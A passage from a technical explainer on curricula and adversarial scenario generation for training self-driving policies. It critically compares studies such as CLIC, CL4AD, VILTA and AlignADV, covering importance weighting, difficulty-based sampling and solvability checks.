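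Importance weights can correct the bias from selecting episodes by outcome. In the even mix, a crash gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 and a near miss a weight of 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. The average crash penalty for driving on returns to 0.5 × 200 × 0.002 = 0.2 points. The standard deviation of a single episode's penalty also falls, from 6.3 points with natural sampling (about 32 times the average) to 0.2 points with the weighted even mix, so the same precision takes about a thousandth as many episodes. Ordinary rewards become somewhat noisier, because there are fewer near misses to average over and each has about double the weight.

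Such weights are hard to compute for the generators in earlier sections because they depend on how likely each movement is in real traffic and how likely the generator was to choose it. KING has no probabilities for the steering and throttle commands it finds. CAT has a traffic prior, but it always picks the path with the highest score. Harmless paths that it never picks are missing from the attacked episodes, so weighting those episodes cannot account for them. To make the weights work, CAT would have to choose randomly among its 32 paths, with a nonzero probability for each.

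Long attacks also cause a problem because an episode's weight is the product of the weights at each step. If a generator makes each of 80 steps twice as likely as in real traffic, the episode's weight is 1/2^80, which is practically zero. If it does this at only three steps, the weight is 1/8. Importance weighting therefore works much better with attacks confined to a few critical moments than with paths altered from start to finish.

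Correct weights make training on dangerous scenarios equivalent, on average, to training in ordinary traffic, but with less noise. Training therefore no longer optimizes the min-max objective, and how cautious the policy becomes depends on the crash penalty and on the traffic model that supplies the natural probabilities. A developer who doubts that model, or expects more danger on the road than in the recordings, may want to leave dangerous scenarios partly overweighted.

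Weights based on outcomes also go out of date. As the policy improves, some encounters that used to end in crashes become near misses, so the ratio between the two changes. A weight calculated from last week's drives would then exaggerate the risk of the situations in which the policy has improved most. Developers who sort episodes by outcome therefore have to keep measuring how often each outcome occurs.

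## CLIC and other curricula: choosing which scenarios to train on

CAT picks base scenes at random, so it wastes episodes on scenes the policy always passes. A curriculum can use those episodes better, but someone has to decide how difficult the training scenarios should be and how many of each kind to include.

*Continual Driving Policy Optimization with Closed-Loop Individualized Curricula* (Niu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced CLIC, which trains mostly on scenarios that the current policy will probably fail. CLIC selects these scenarios from a library of attacks that a generator had already built against a different policy, rather than generating its own.

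### How CLIC picks scenarios

The library holds 65,494 scenarios on a straight three-lane highway about 200 metres long. In each, up to four cars attack the ego vehicle along fixed paths for at most four seconds. The policy that the generator originally attacked had an accident in 81% of the scenarios, but an untrained network had one in only 38%. An untrained network hardly steers or brakes, so attacks designed around the original policy's movements often miss it.

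CLIC trains in ten rounds. At the start of each round, the current policy drives 4,096 randomly drawn scenarios, and the program records which ones end in a collision or with the car off the road. A small neural network, the difficulty predictor, learns from these results to estimate the probability of an accident. Its input is the ego vehicle's starting state and the attackers' full paths. It then scores the whole library, and CLIC draws 128 scenarios for training. If $\hat{q}_j$ is the predicted probability of an accident in scenario $j$, the chance of drawing that scenario is

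$$P_j = \frac{\hat{q}_j}{\sum_i \hat{q}_i}$$

The policy drives each of the 128 scenarios ten times while it learns with SAC, a reinforcement learning algorithm also used in SafeBench. Over ten rounds, it trains on at most 1,280 scenarios, or 2% of the library.

To test whether scenario selection follows the policy's weaknesses, Niu and colleagues impaired a trained policy's perception of cars ahead on its left. The share of selected scenarios with a car in that position rose from 17% to 28%.

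### What the selection gained

Niu and colleagues compared CLIC with other ways of choosing training scenarios, with five training runs for each. They tested every policy on the whole library.

| Training scenarios | Success rate | Success where the untrained policy failed | Success where the untrained policy passed | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 62.0% | – | – | 27.0 m/s |
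| Random | 75.4% | 55.5% | 87.4% | 31.4 m/s |
| Half random, half known failures | 76.4% | 58.4% | 87.2% | 30.8 m/s |
| Known failures only | 77.5% | 60.3% | 87.9% | 28.6 m/s |
| CLIC | 79.8% | 62.3% | 90.3% | 28.9 m/s |

Policies trained with CLIC had nearly a fifth fewer accidents than those trained on randomly selected scenarios. The test scenarios came from the training library, but memorisation can't explain the result because each policy had trained on so few of them. The test doesn't show how the policies would handle attacks from another generator or curved roads.

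The predictor's own contribution is less certain. CLIC beat training on known failures by 2.2 points, about as much as results varied between training runs. The test drives in each round already produced roughly 800 to 1,600 failures, and CLIC needed only 128 scenarios. A predictor would be more useful for a policy that rarely fails, but it would have fewer failures to learn from. If a policy failed once in 1,000 scenarios, 4,096 test drives would yield about four failures.

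The result also depends on tuning. When Niu and colleagues raised SAC's exploration setting from 0.1 to 0.15, CLIC's success rate fell to 76.5%, which removed three quarters of its lead over random selection. They chose 0.1 by experiment but report no similar search for the random baseline.

CLIC's policy drove 8% slower than the one trained on random scenarios, and the policy trained only on failures drove 9% slower. Based on the merge example, we would expect policies to drive more slowly when dangerous scenarios make up more of their training. CLIC's policy also braked and accelerated more abruptly.

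### Two rules for difficulty

CLIC weights a scenario by the policy's chance of failing it. If $p$ is the chance of success, the weight is $1-p$. Another common rule uses $p(1-p)$, which is highest when the policy succeeds half the time. For a library of three scenarios, the rules give very different training mixes:

| Chance of success | Weight by failure, $1-p$ | Share of episodes | Weight by $p(1-p)$ | Share of episodes |
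|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 65% | 0.02 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 33% | 0.25 | 86% |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 1% | 0.02 | 7% |

As with crashes and near misses, a policy learns most from a mix of outcomes, and the second rule measures how mixed they are. Score a success as 1 and a crash as 0, so that the average is $p$. A success is then $1-p$ above average and a crash is $p$ below it, and the average squared difference is

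$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

This is zero when every drive ends the same way.

Since $p(1-p)$ is the failure weight multiplied by $p$, the two rules give similar weights to scenarios the policy usually passes. They differ most on scenarios it almost always fails. Failure weighting gives these the most weight, which is useful if the policy can learn to pass them but wasteful if no driver could. Suppose 100 of 1,000 scenarios are unavoidable crashes. Under failure weighting, they take up 53% of training when the policy passes 90% of the other scenarios, and this wasted share rises to 85% when it passes 98%. CLIC doesn't filter out such scenarios, so we can't tell how many of its remaining accidents were avoidable.

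Weighting by $p(1-p)$ assumes that the policy can't yet learn from a scenario it never passes. The weighting drops unavoidable crashes without a separate check, but it also drops scenarios that a better driver would pass. Those scenarios return to training only if the policy becomes able to pass them by practicing on others and the developer keeps testing it on them.

CLIC couldn't simply switch to the second rule. Its attackers follow fixed paths, and in the test drives the policy always takes its most probable action, so repeating a drive gives the same result. A prediction of 0.5 therefore means that the predictor can't classify the scenario, and $p(1-p)$ would select such scenarios. AlignADV instead predicts success from the policy's behaviour.

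### The second rule on 80,000 scenes

Koprulu, Paz and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving*, tested $p(1-p)$ and several other weighting rules on recorded Waymo scenes. Here $p$ is the share of cars in a scene that reach their goals. They used GPUDrive, a simulator that runs hundreds of scenes at once, with one policy driving all the cars. Their system, CL4AD, ranks scenes by weight and draws the highest-ranked ones most often. It also favours scenes it hasn't used for a while, because their weights may be out of date.

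With 80,000 training scenes, sampling by $p(1-p)$ took 72% fewer simulation steps than uniform sampling to reach 99% success on test scenes. A simple rule that favoured scenes with many vehicles did equally well at that size, but not on smaller training sets.

The 99% figure is also less impressive than it sounds, because a car counts as successful even if it hits something on the way, and the goals in the test scenes are only about one second's drive away. A stricter version of the rule, which counted only cars that reached their goals without colliding or leaving the road, was the slowest of the adaptive curricula with 1,000 scenes.

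Measuring $p$ across cars also skews the choice of scenes. If one of two cars fails, the weight is 0.25, but if one of twenty fails, it is 0.0475. The rule therefore favored scenes with little traffic more as training progressed. The resulting policies also drove less like humans than those trained with uniform sampling. On a score for how closely the cars matched human drivers in staying on the road, where 1 is best, uniform sampling reached 0.90 and $p(1-p)$ reached 0.69. When the policy drove only the ego vehicle and the other cars replayed their recordings, the scores were 0.80 and 0.42. Koprulu and colleagues point out that the policies weren't rewarded for humanlike driving, and that uniform sampling stays closer to the recorded data.

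### Rare categories and repeated scenarios

The choice of scenarios depends on the kind of danger as well as the difficulty, because a library may contain far more of one kind than another. Suppose it holds 900 cut-ins, 90 left turns and 10 pedestrian crossings, and the policy trains for 1,000 episodes.

| Sampling rule | Cut-in episodes | Left-turn episodes | Crossing episodes | Repeats of each crossing |
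|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every scenario equally likely | 900 | 90 | 10 | 1 |
| Equal share for each category | 333 | 333 | 333 | 33 |
| Share by square root of category size | 703 | 222 | 74 | 7 |

Uniform sampling gives crossings 1% of the episodes, which is probably too few to learn from. Equal shares fix that, but the policy then sees only about a third of the cut-ins, and it drives each crossing about 33 times. By then it may have learned to brake at ten particular spots instead of watching for pedestrians. The square-root rule gives more practice on crossings than uniform sampling, with less repetition than equal shares.

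Weighting by failure also shifts training toward the categories the policy handles worst. If the policy fails 5% of cut-ins, 10% of left turns and 60% of crossings, the crossings get 10% of the episodes, so each of the ten crossings appears ten times. But once the policy has memorised them, its measured failure rate on crossings drops to nearly zero and they almost disappear from training, even though it might still hit the pedestrian at a crossing it hasn't trained on.

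A curriculum that measures difficulty on its own training scenarios can't detect this kind of overfitting. The developer would have to measure difficulty on held-out crossings. With only ten crossings, holding out three leaves seven for training, and the developer can learn very little from three tests about how often the policy fails.

Rare categories are also hard for CLIC's predictor to score. CLIC tests about 6% of its library in each round. A random 6% of this smaller library would contain, on average, less than one crossing, so the predictor would have almost no basis for scoring the other crossings. Testing a fixed number of scenarios from each category would help. CLIC's own library can't be used to measure how serious the problem is, because every scenario in it is an attack on the same kind of highway.

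### Making new versions of rare scenes

A generator can reduce the repetition by turning ten crossings into hundreds of different ones. *Automatic Curriculum Learning for Driving Scenarios* (Abouelazm, Weinstein and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar method for junctions without traffic lights in CARLA. The program places cars and obstacles at random and keeps up to 1,000 scenarios that are useful for the current policy. After the policy has trained on some of these, an editor makes two random changes to each, such as adding a car or changing a car's speed. The program keeps the edited version if it is also useful.

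The program measures a scenario's usefulness by how far the reward from successful drives exceeds the policy's own estimate. If a drive earns 1 for success and 0 for a crash, and the policy correctly estimates its average reward as $p$, a success beats the estimate by $1-p$ and happens with probability $p$. The average is again $p(1-p)$, so scenarios that are too easy or too hard get little weight.

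Abouelazm and colleagues tested the curriculum-trained policy on junctions it hadn't trained on. In moderate traffic it succeeded in 80% of scenarios, compared with 71% for a policy trained on random scenarios and 45% for one trained on a fixed set. In the densest traffic the rates were 56%, 35% and 16%. The curriculum-trained policy was also faster than the one trained on random scenarios, so overcaution doesn't explain its lower crash rate.

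However, the policy trained on random scenarios was still catching up when training ended. In dense traffic, its success rate rose from 12% to 35% over the second million updates, while that of the curriculum-trained policy rose from 50% to 56%. Longer training would show whether the curriculum leads to a better policy or only reaches the same performance sooner. The experiment also did not include a version without the editor, so its results don't separate the benefit of new variants from that of choosing scenarios well.

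*CurricuVLM* (2025) describes a system that uses a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, to identify a policy's weaknesses, then prepares training scenarios that target them. On Waymo scenes, policies trained this way beat the baselines on safety, efficiency and reaching their destinations, in both ordinary and dangerous traffic. Such a diagnosis could find a weakness at crossings that an average success rate would hide. But Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *VILTA* that CurricuVLM resamples scenarios from an existing dataset. If that dataset has only ten crossings, the system can train the policy only on those ten, even when the diagnosis is correct.

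VILTA uses a vision-language model to create dangerous scenarios by editing a nearby car's expected path. Fixed rules choose the car and a dangerous manoeuvre for it, such as a sudden brake or a cut-in, before the model edits the path. Other software then smooths the path so that a real car could follow it. The curriculum simply alternates between ordinary and dangerous scenarios, regardless of how well the policy is doing.

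Across three CARLA towns, the policy trained with VILTA crashed in 34% of dangerous tests on average, compared with 57% for one trained with CAT and 48% for VLM-RL, an existing policy trained without VILTA's attacks. In ordinary traffic, the rates were 21%, 29% and 25%. These rates are consistent with 19, 26 and 23 crashes in 90 drives each, so the differences could easily be chance. The gap in dangerous tests is larger, but VILTA's rules also chose the attacking car in those tests. No run used the same attacks on a different schedule, so the experiment doesn't show whether VILTA's alternating schedule helps.

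*Evaluation as Evolution* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the policy in rounds, with a schedule that makes the generator push harder toward a crash over time. Each round generates attacks against the current policy and then fine-tunes the policy on them. The generator starts from a learned model of traffic and steers only a few vehicles that are repeatedly involved in risky encounters, while a penalty keeps the result close to ordinary traffic. The generator found 9% more collisions than the best earlier method on nuScenes and up to 21% more on nuPlan. Guo and colleagues also report that fine-tuning on these attacks made the policy more robust. The collision counts alone wouldn't establish that, because training on the additional crashes might not improve the policy.

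### Do hard scenarios crowd out easier skills?

A policy that trains mostly on emergencies may get worse at ordinary driving. The overall success rate can hide this, since new successes may outnumber the losses. CLIC's results let readers count both. Relative to the untrained network, CLIC's policy gained successes in about 24% of the library and lost them in 6%. Random selection gained 21% and lost 8%, and training only on failures gained 23% and lost 7 to 8%.

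Niu and colleagues write that training only on failures makes a policy forget simple scenarios. But by their own measure, a policy trained on randomly selected scenarios forgot just as many. Some of this forgetting may not be a loss of skill, because the untrained network often passed by driving straight ahead while the attack missed.

CLIC probably still trains on easy scenarios because there are so many of them. If 90% of the scenarios in a library each have a 0.02 chance of failure and the rest each have a 0.5 chance, the easy ones still get 26% of the draws.

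A much larger experiment at Waymo provides better evidence. In *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*, Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) scored the difficulty of more than five million ten-second recordings. They trained their scoring model on simulations in which several other driving systems crashed or nearly crashed. This gave the model 5,600 failures to learn from, avoiding the shortage that would hamper CLIC's predictor. But the scores measure a recording's general difficulty, so they don't change as the policy improves.

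The researchers sorted the recordings into ten equal groups by difficulty and trained a policy by imitation on different mixtures of these groups. Every recording includes a drive to copy, so even the hard examples are solvable. The test set was a random sample of ordinary driving, and the results are averages over ten training runs.

| Training data | Collision rate | Any failure | Progress relative to the recorded drive |
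|---|---|---|---|
| All recordings | 1.46% | 3.33% | 81.2% |
| Random tenth | 1.50% | 3.28% | 81.1% |
| Easiest tenth | 4.15% | 5.91% | 81.9% |
| Hardest tenth | 1.23% | 3.10% | 78.0% |
| Fixed mixture, mostly hard | 1.17% | 3.07% | 80.7% |
| Gradual shift toward hard | 1.25% | 2.92% | 80.5% |

"Any failure" means a collision, driving off the road or leaving the planned route. A random tenth of the data worked as well as all of it, which suggests that most ordinary recordings add little. All three mixtures that favoured hard recordings reduced collisions.

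Policies trained on the hardest tenth or the fixed mixture did much better than the baseline on hard test recordings, but they left the route or the road more often on easy ones, a loss not visible in the averages. The gradual schedule largely avoided this loss but improved less on the hardest recordings. It started with equal shares and ended with about 36% of training on the hardest tenth and less than 1% on the easiest, while the fixed mixture spent 57% on the hardest tenth throughout.

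Each of these policies trained from scratch, and some saw few easy examples, so strictly speaking they hadn't forgotten anything. But the practical result is the same, and Koprulu and colleagues saw it too. When CL4AD drew only on the 100 highest-ranked of 1,000 scenes, the policy learned to reach its goals sooner, but early in training it collided and left the road more often. These differences had disappeared by the end of training.

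### Does an easy-to-hard order help?

Mahmoud, Billing and colleagues (2023), in *How to train a self-driving vehicle*, question whether curricula help at all. They trained a very small network to steer along empty single-lane roads. One version trained on a single road until it completed it 100 times in a row. Two others trained on 100 different roads, one in random order and the other from gentle bends to sharp ones, and moved to the next road each time they completed one. The researchers then scored each version on 100 new roads by how well it stayed centred and aligned with the lane.

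They also repeated the training with a replay buffer, a memory of earlier driving steps from which the algorithm keeps learning.

| Training roads | Score without replay buffer | Score with replay buffer |
|---|---|---|
| One road, repeated | 79% | 62% |
| 100 roads, random order | 68% | 79% |
| 100 roads, easy to hard | 82% | 72% |

Without the buffer, the easy-to-hard order was best, but only three points ahead of repeating one road. With the buffer, random order was better. This matters because many reinforcement learning algorithms rely on replay buffers, including SAC, which CLIC uses. But the buffer in this experiment was unusually small. It held 1,000 steps, less than one complete drive, while CLIC's holds up to a million. Mahmoud and colleagues found that larger buffers did even worse, but they don't report those tests in detail. They also mention no repeated training runs, so luck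 may account for some of the differences.

In a second task, the car had to adjust its speed for a pedestrian who might cross at any moment. The researchers saw no clear way to rank these scenarios by difficulty, so they used an essentially random order. The trained policy hit nobody in 100 tests. That left no room for improvement, so the task couldn't show whether a curriculum would have helped.

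The studies that found a benefit (CLIC, CL4AD and Abouelazm and colleagues' program) kept measuring how the current policy performed, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues fixed the order in advance by the shape of the road. CLIC also tested two fixed curricula. One added scenarios with more attackers in stages and reached 76.2% success. The other ordered the library by the difficulty the predictor assigned at the start and reached 73.0%. Random selection reached 75.4%, so a fixed order brought little or no benefit here too.

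## AlignADV: solvable scenarios matched to the policy's current ability

AlignADV, which Mei and colleagues presented in June 2026, keeps CAT's way of choosing an attacking path but adds a check that CAT lacks, which is whether any driver could have survived the attack. An expert driver tests candidate attacks in advance, and the results retrain the generator to propose survivable ones. AlignADV also replaces CAT's random choice of scenes, which includes ones the policy has already mastered. A second network predicts how the current policy would do in each scenario, and training concentrates on the predicted failures.

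The full system crashed about a quarter less often than CAT in ordinary traffic. Most of that gain came from the choice of scenarios. The evidence that unsolvable attacks were limiting CAT's performance is much weaker.

### Retraining the generator

The generator starts out as DenseTNT, the predictor that CAT also uses, and proposes 32 future paths for the attacking vehicle in each recorded scene. Before any policy training, Mei and colleagues insert each path into the scene and let a rule-based expert drive the ego vehicle. They label the path solvable if the expert avoids a collision and covers at least 85% of its route.

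The route condition excludes attacks that the expert survives only by standing still, as the car did in STRIVE's roundabout scenario.

The program then pairs one solvable path $\tau_w$ with one unsolvable path $\tau_l$, both drawn at random from the same scene. It skips scenes in which the expert passes all 32 paths. If the expert fails all 32, the program pairs two unsolvable paths and marks as preferred the one on which the expert completed more of the route, provided the difference exceeds two percentage points. Such pairs can only train the generator to cause the crash later.

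Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the pairs to retrain the predictor. The method comes from language models, where it makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. Let $G_\psi(\tau \mid X)$ be the probability that the predictor gives to path $\tau$, where $X$ is the map and the first second of movement, and let $G_{\text{ref}}$ be the same for a frozen copy of the original predictor. The loss is

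$$L(\psi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{G_\psi(\tau_w \mid X)}{G_{\text{ref}}(\tau_w \mid X)} - \beta \log\frac{G_\psi(\tau_l \mid X)}{G_{\text{ref}}(\tau_l \mid X)}\right)\right]$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ and the average runs over all pairs. The first fraction is how much more probable the solvable path has become since retraining began, and the second is the same for the unsolvable path. The loss falls as the first grows relative to the second. The constant $\beta$ sets how closely the predictor has to stay to the original. Mei and colleagues use 0.05, which allows large departures.

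If both paths start with a probability of 10%, the loss is 0.693. It drops to 0.659 if the solvable path rises to 20% and the unsolvable one falls to 5%. But it drops slightly further, to 0.654, if the solvable path instead falls to 5% and the unsolvable one to 1%. In that case, 14 percentage points of probability move to paths outside the pair.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) documents this effect in language models, where probability sometimes moved to words that meant the opposite of the preferred one. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports it on test data as well, and gives similarity between preferred and rejected answers as an important cause. Two paths for the same car, starting at the same place and speed, are often similar too.

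Retraining in AlignADV evidently didn't shift probability to unsolvable paths. Mei and colleagues report that it cut the number of unsolvable paths from 606 to 20 and raised the solvable share from 96.05% to 99.87%. These percentages fit a total of 15,360 paths, or 32 candidates in each of the experiment's 480 scenes. The paths stayed about as dangerous and as varied as before. The lowest time-to-collision averaged 0.58 seconds both before and after retraining, and the average distance between candidate paths fell only from 2.77 to 2.71 metres.

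CAT's score uses a path's probability as a measure of how ordinary the movement is, but after retraining, a high probability can also mean that the expert survives the attack. Mei and colleagues don't report whether the new paths resemble recorded traffic as closely as the old ones did.

Even after retraining, the generator can still use one of the remaining unsolvable paths, because the expert doesn't drive again once policy training begins. For the training scenes, it may be simpler to delete the paths that the expert failed, if the predictor proposes the same 32 paths whenever it receives the same scene. Retraining would be more useful for new scenes, but the 99.87% figure appears to include the scenes that supplied the pairs, so it doesn't measure how well the improvement carries over to new ones.

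### What the expert knows

The expert is given the exact future positions of every other vehicle. It projects its own path with the kinematic bicycle model and checks whether its outline will overlap with another vehicle's. If a collision is coming from the front or side, it brakes hard. If a car is about to hit it from behind and the road ahead is clear, it accelerates. Otherwise it follows its lane, and it never swerves to avoid a crash.

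The labels can therefore be wrong in both directions. An attack is labeled unsolvable if changing lanes is the only escape. More seriously, an attack that no driver could see coming can be labeled solvable.

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 metres per second when another car, travelling at 8 metres per second, cuts in five metres ahead. If the ego vehicle starts braking at that moment, it must decelerate at 14.4 metres per second squared to avoid a collision, far more than a normal car can manage. But the expert has information about the cut-in two seconds earlier. If it brakes at 3 metres per second squared from then on, it is 11 metres behind the other car at the cut-in and closing at 6 metres per second. It then needs to brake at 1.6 metres per second squared.

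The expert passes this scenario easily, so AlignADV labels it "solvable" and its filter can't remove it. A policy without the expert's knowledge can pass only by slowing down whenever a car drives in the next lane. Enough training on such scenarios would make the policy overcautious, as in the merge example, where an attack looked like ordinary traffic until it was too late.

Imitating an expert can also cause problems when the expert has information the policy lacks. In an example from *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020), one door earns 2 points, the others lose 2, and only the expert knows which is which. The expert always opens the right door, but a learner that copies it sees a different door opened each time and ends up choosing at random. With eleven doors, choosing at random loses 1.64 points on average.

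Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, measured the effect in CARLA. They stopped the expert from reacting to road users outside the learner's camera view, and made it brake for nearby hazards instead of relying on exact speeds. The expert drove as well as before, but the average driving score of the policies that imitated it rose from 22.5 to 34.1 on long routes and from 83.6 to 84.9 on short ones. This result applies to AlignADV only by analogy, because AlignADV's policy doesn't imitate its expert. The expert's extra knowledge instead affects which scenarios the policy trains on.

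A fairer check would give the expert only the information a driver could have at the time. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, require the ego vehicle to continue its original movements until the attack is visible and a short reaction delay has passed (0.6 seconds in their braking scenario). The scenario counts as avoidable if a safe path exists from then on.

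That path could still depend on knowing the attacker's next moves, so Zeng and colleagues also tested a driver that only brakes in its lane after the delay. It avoided a collision in all 284 of their valid scenarios and never needed to brake harder than 2 metres per second squared, so these attacks were fair but rather mild.

The choice of judge can greatly change how many crashes count as solvable. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) replaced the ego vehicle's response in generated crashes with that of a "careful and competent" driver, a standard from UN rules for automated lane keeping. This driver, which has a reaction delay and can only brake, avoided 7.3% of STRIVE's crashes, 44.8% of those from a generator called SafeSim, and 21.1% of those from a rule-based imitation of CAT. Two other driver models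 avoided 36.4% and 15.0% of the crashes from the CAT imitation. By contrast, STRIVE's own search, which could use the attacker's future moves, had found an escape from 86.8% of its crashes.

These figures aren't directly comparable with AlignADV's 96%, because Xiao and colleagues counted only attacks that had caused a crash, while the 96% covers all candidate paths, many of them harmless. But the figures suggest that many more than 4% of CAT's successful attacks would be unavoidable without foresight. Testing AlignADV's candidate paths with a driver like KING's expert, which projects the other cars' current movements, would show how many of the solvable labels depend on foresight.

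### Predicting success without driving

CLIC had the policy drive a sample of the scenarios in its library to find out which ones the policy failed. AlignADV instead predicts failures with a network that receives information about the policy in general and about its likely behaviour in a given scenario.

The general part is a "behavioural fingerprint", a list of the policy's steering and acceleration commands in 149 fixed situations, or probe states. Mei and colleagues chose these states by grouping a large number of recorded states and taking the centre of each group, then adding the states with the lowest time-to-collision. The two commands per state give 298 numbers, which can be computed without any driving and change as the policy learns.

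The idea goes back at least to *Policy Evaluation Networks* (Harb, Schaul and colleagues, 2020), which predicted a policy's expected return from its outputs in a set of probing states and learned those states during training. *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2022) reports that ten such states were enough for two simple simulated robots, while a third robot needed more.

For a given scenario, the program takes 20 moments from the previous policy's drive, including the start and the moments of greatest danger, and computes what the current policy would do in each. It then adds estimates of future reward. TD3, the learning algorithm, trains two networks called critics to make these estimates. AlignADV uses the policy's own two critics and four more from two expert policies that finished training earlier. It includes the extra critics because a policy's own critics tend to overestimate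 future reward early in training.

The network uses these inputs to predict the probability of success, $\hat p$. It learned from policies saved at different stages of training. The 20 moments came from one version's drive, and the outcome came from the next version's drive in the same scenario. The network stays frozen while the new policy trains, so its predictions may become less accurate if the new policy behaves in ways that none of the saved ones did. Mei and colleagues suggest updating the network during training as future work.

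The network predicted the outcome correctly in 72.9% of cases. Its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher $\hat p$ than a randomly chosen failure, was 0.786 (guessing gives 0.5). Using only the most pessimistic reward estimate gave an AUC of 0.674. Of the tenth of cases the network rated most likely to fail, 88.5% failed.

The fingerprint contributes little to this. Removing it lowers the AUC only to 0.781, while removing the summary statistics of the reward estimates lowers it to 0.752. The policy's commands in the scenario and its critics' estimates probably already contain most of the information the fingerprint would add.

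In a separate test, a network that received only the fingerprint predicted the average success rates of 146 policies with an average error of 2.2 percentage points. Because policies usually improve as they train, a network that could only tell early versions from late ones might do nearly as well. A prediction based on the number of training steps would have been a useful comparison.

### A library that grows

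Every 25,000 simulation steps, the program recomputes $\hat p$ for each scenario in the library and sets its weight to $1-\hat p$, as CLIC does. A scenario with a predicted success rate of 30% therefore comes up seven times as often as one with 90%.

The library starts with the recorded scenes. At the beginning of each episode, the program draws a scenario and decides at random whether to turn it into a new attack. At step $t$ of a million-step run, the chance that it does so is

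$$\min\left(0.9,\; 1.8\,\frac{t}{1{,}000{,}000}\right)$$

The chance is zero at the start, 45% after 250,000 steps, and 90% from 500,000 steps onward. New attacks join the library, which holds up to five for each recorded scene and drops the oldest to make room. With 382 training scenes, the library can hold at most 2,292 scenarios.

This schedule limits the predictor's influence. In the second half of training, only one episode in ten has the policy drive the scenario that the predictor scored. The other nine use an attack generated after the predictor last ran, so the prediction only helped decide which scene the program would attack.

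### Results

Mei and colleagues ran their experiments in MetaDrive with 480 Waymo scenes, 382 for training and 98 for testing. They compared random sampling with two alternatives to their predictor. The static sampler ranks scenarios by fixed measures of complexity and risk, and the history-based one uses the policy's earlier results in each scenario. The ranges in the table are standard deviations across training runs, but the paper doesn't give the number of runs.

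| Training | Crash rate, ordinary traffic | Route completion, ordinary traffic | Crash rate, attacks | Route completion, attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 18.65% ± 2.70 | 73.69% ± 1.99 | 40.31% ± 1.49 | 65.77% ± 1.05 |
| CAT | 15.95% ± 1.30 | 75.73% ± 1.53 | 35.77% ± 1.95 | 67.68% ± 2.39 |
| Solvable attacks, random sampling | 14.79% ± 2.57 | 77.84% ± 1.14 | 33.27% ± 1.34 | 70.10% ± 1.54 |
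| Solvable attacks, static sampling | 14.70% ± 2.32 | 74.47% ± 2.44 | 35.50% ± 4.37 | 66.21% ± 3.69 |
| Solvable attacks, history-based sampling | 14.85% ± 1.07 | 77.13% ± 0.69 | 34.97% ± 1.85 | 69.22% ± 1.31 |
| Solvable attacks, predicted failure (full system) | 11.80% ± 1.78 | 79.30% ± 1.54 | 31.37% ± 3.51 | 71.66% ± 1.93 |

In ordinary traffic, the full system crashed 4.15 percentage points less often than CAT, a relative drop of 26%. If each method was trained five times, this difference is about four times its standard error, and the 4.4-point difference under attack is about two and a half times its standard error. So the improvement probably isn't due to a lucky training run. But four points is only about four of the 98 test scenes, and another set of scenes might give a different figure.

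CAT also did less well here than in its original experiment, where it reduced crashes in ordinary traffic by 6.5 points compared with log replay, to 13.4%. Here the reduction was only 2.7 points. The two experiments used different scenes, so their results aren't directly comparable, but the 26% would have been smaller if CAT had matched its original gain here.

The static and history-based samplers were no better than random sampling. All three had crash rates within 0.2 points of each other in ordinary traffic, and random sampling did slightly better under attack. Only the predictor helped, lowering the crash rate by 3 points in ordinary traffic and 1.9 under attack. Mei and colleagues attribute this to the predictor estimating the policy's current ability instead of relying on past drives. But the predictor also used the critics of two expert policies, which the history-based sampler didn't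 have. Giving the history-based sampler those critics' estimates would separate the two explanations.

The paper doesn't specify which generator built the test attacks. If it was the retrained one, the policies that trained with solvable attacks had an advantage over CAT's in the last two columns, because policies tend to do best against the generator they trained with.

### Did unsolvable attacks hold CAT back?

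Comparing CAT with randomly sampled solvable attacks directly tests Mei and colleagues' argument against unsolvable attacks. In ordinary traffic, the crash rate was only 1.16 points lower with solvable attacks, less than either method's standard deviation. Under attack, it was 2.5 points lower, but the two methods' ranges still overlap.

The 4% is the share of candidate paths that are unsolvable. The share among the attacks CAT actually used is probably higher, because CAT favours paths that collide with the policy's recent drives, and unsolvable paths usually would. If a quarter of the candidates collide and all the unsolvable ones are among them, 16% of the colliding paths are unsolvable. A small effect would make sense if only 4% of the attacks used were unsolvable, but Mei and colleagues don't report that share, and they need it to support their argument.

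The results also don't show the overcaution that Mei and colleagues blame on unavoidable crashes. If unsolvable attacks had made CAT's policy overcautious, it would probably cover less of its route in ordinary traffic than the log-replay policy, but it covered more (75.73% against 73.69%). This doesn't rule out overcaution, because fewer crashes can raise route completion even when a policy drives too slowly, and the paper gives no speeds or travel times. In CAT's original experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that route completion in ordinary traffic was about the same as with log replay (72.5% against 72.9%).

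The best support for the overcaution argument is indirect. When solvable attacks replaced CAT's in training, route completion in ordinary traffic rose by 2.1 points and crashes fell by 1.2. Avoided crashes could explain at most 1.2 points of the rise, even if each one restored an entire route. Bolder driving could account for the rest, but so could slightly better steering that kept the car on the road more often. The rise is also not much larger than the standard deviations, so it may be partly chance.

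Unsolvable attacks could do more harm with the sampler, which favours them for the same reason CLIC's does. If 4% of a library is unsolvable and the policy passes 85% of the rest, the unsolvable scenarios make up 22% of the draws. Removing them might matter much more than with random sampling. Mei and colleagues didn't train a policy with CAT's original generator and the new sampler, so we can't tell from their results whether the sampler needs solvable attacks to work.

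### The saving in training steps

In the paper's headline result, the full system needed 40.6% fewer training steps than CAT to bring the crash rate in ordinary traffic below 16% (564,274 versus 950,002). Training on solvable attacks with random sampling took 692,842 steps.

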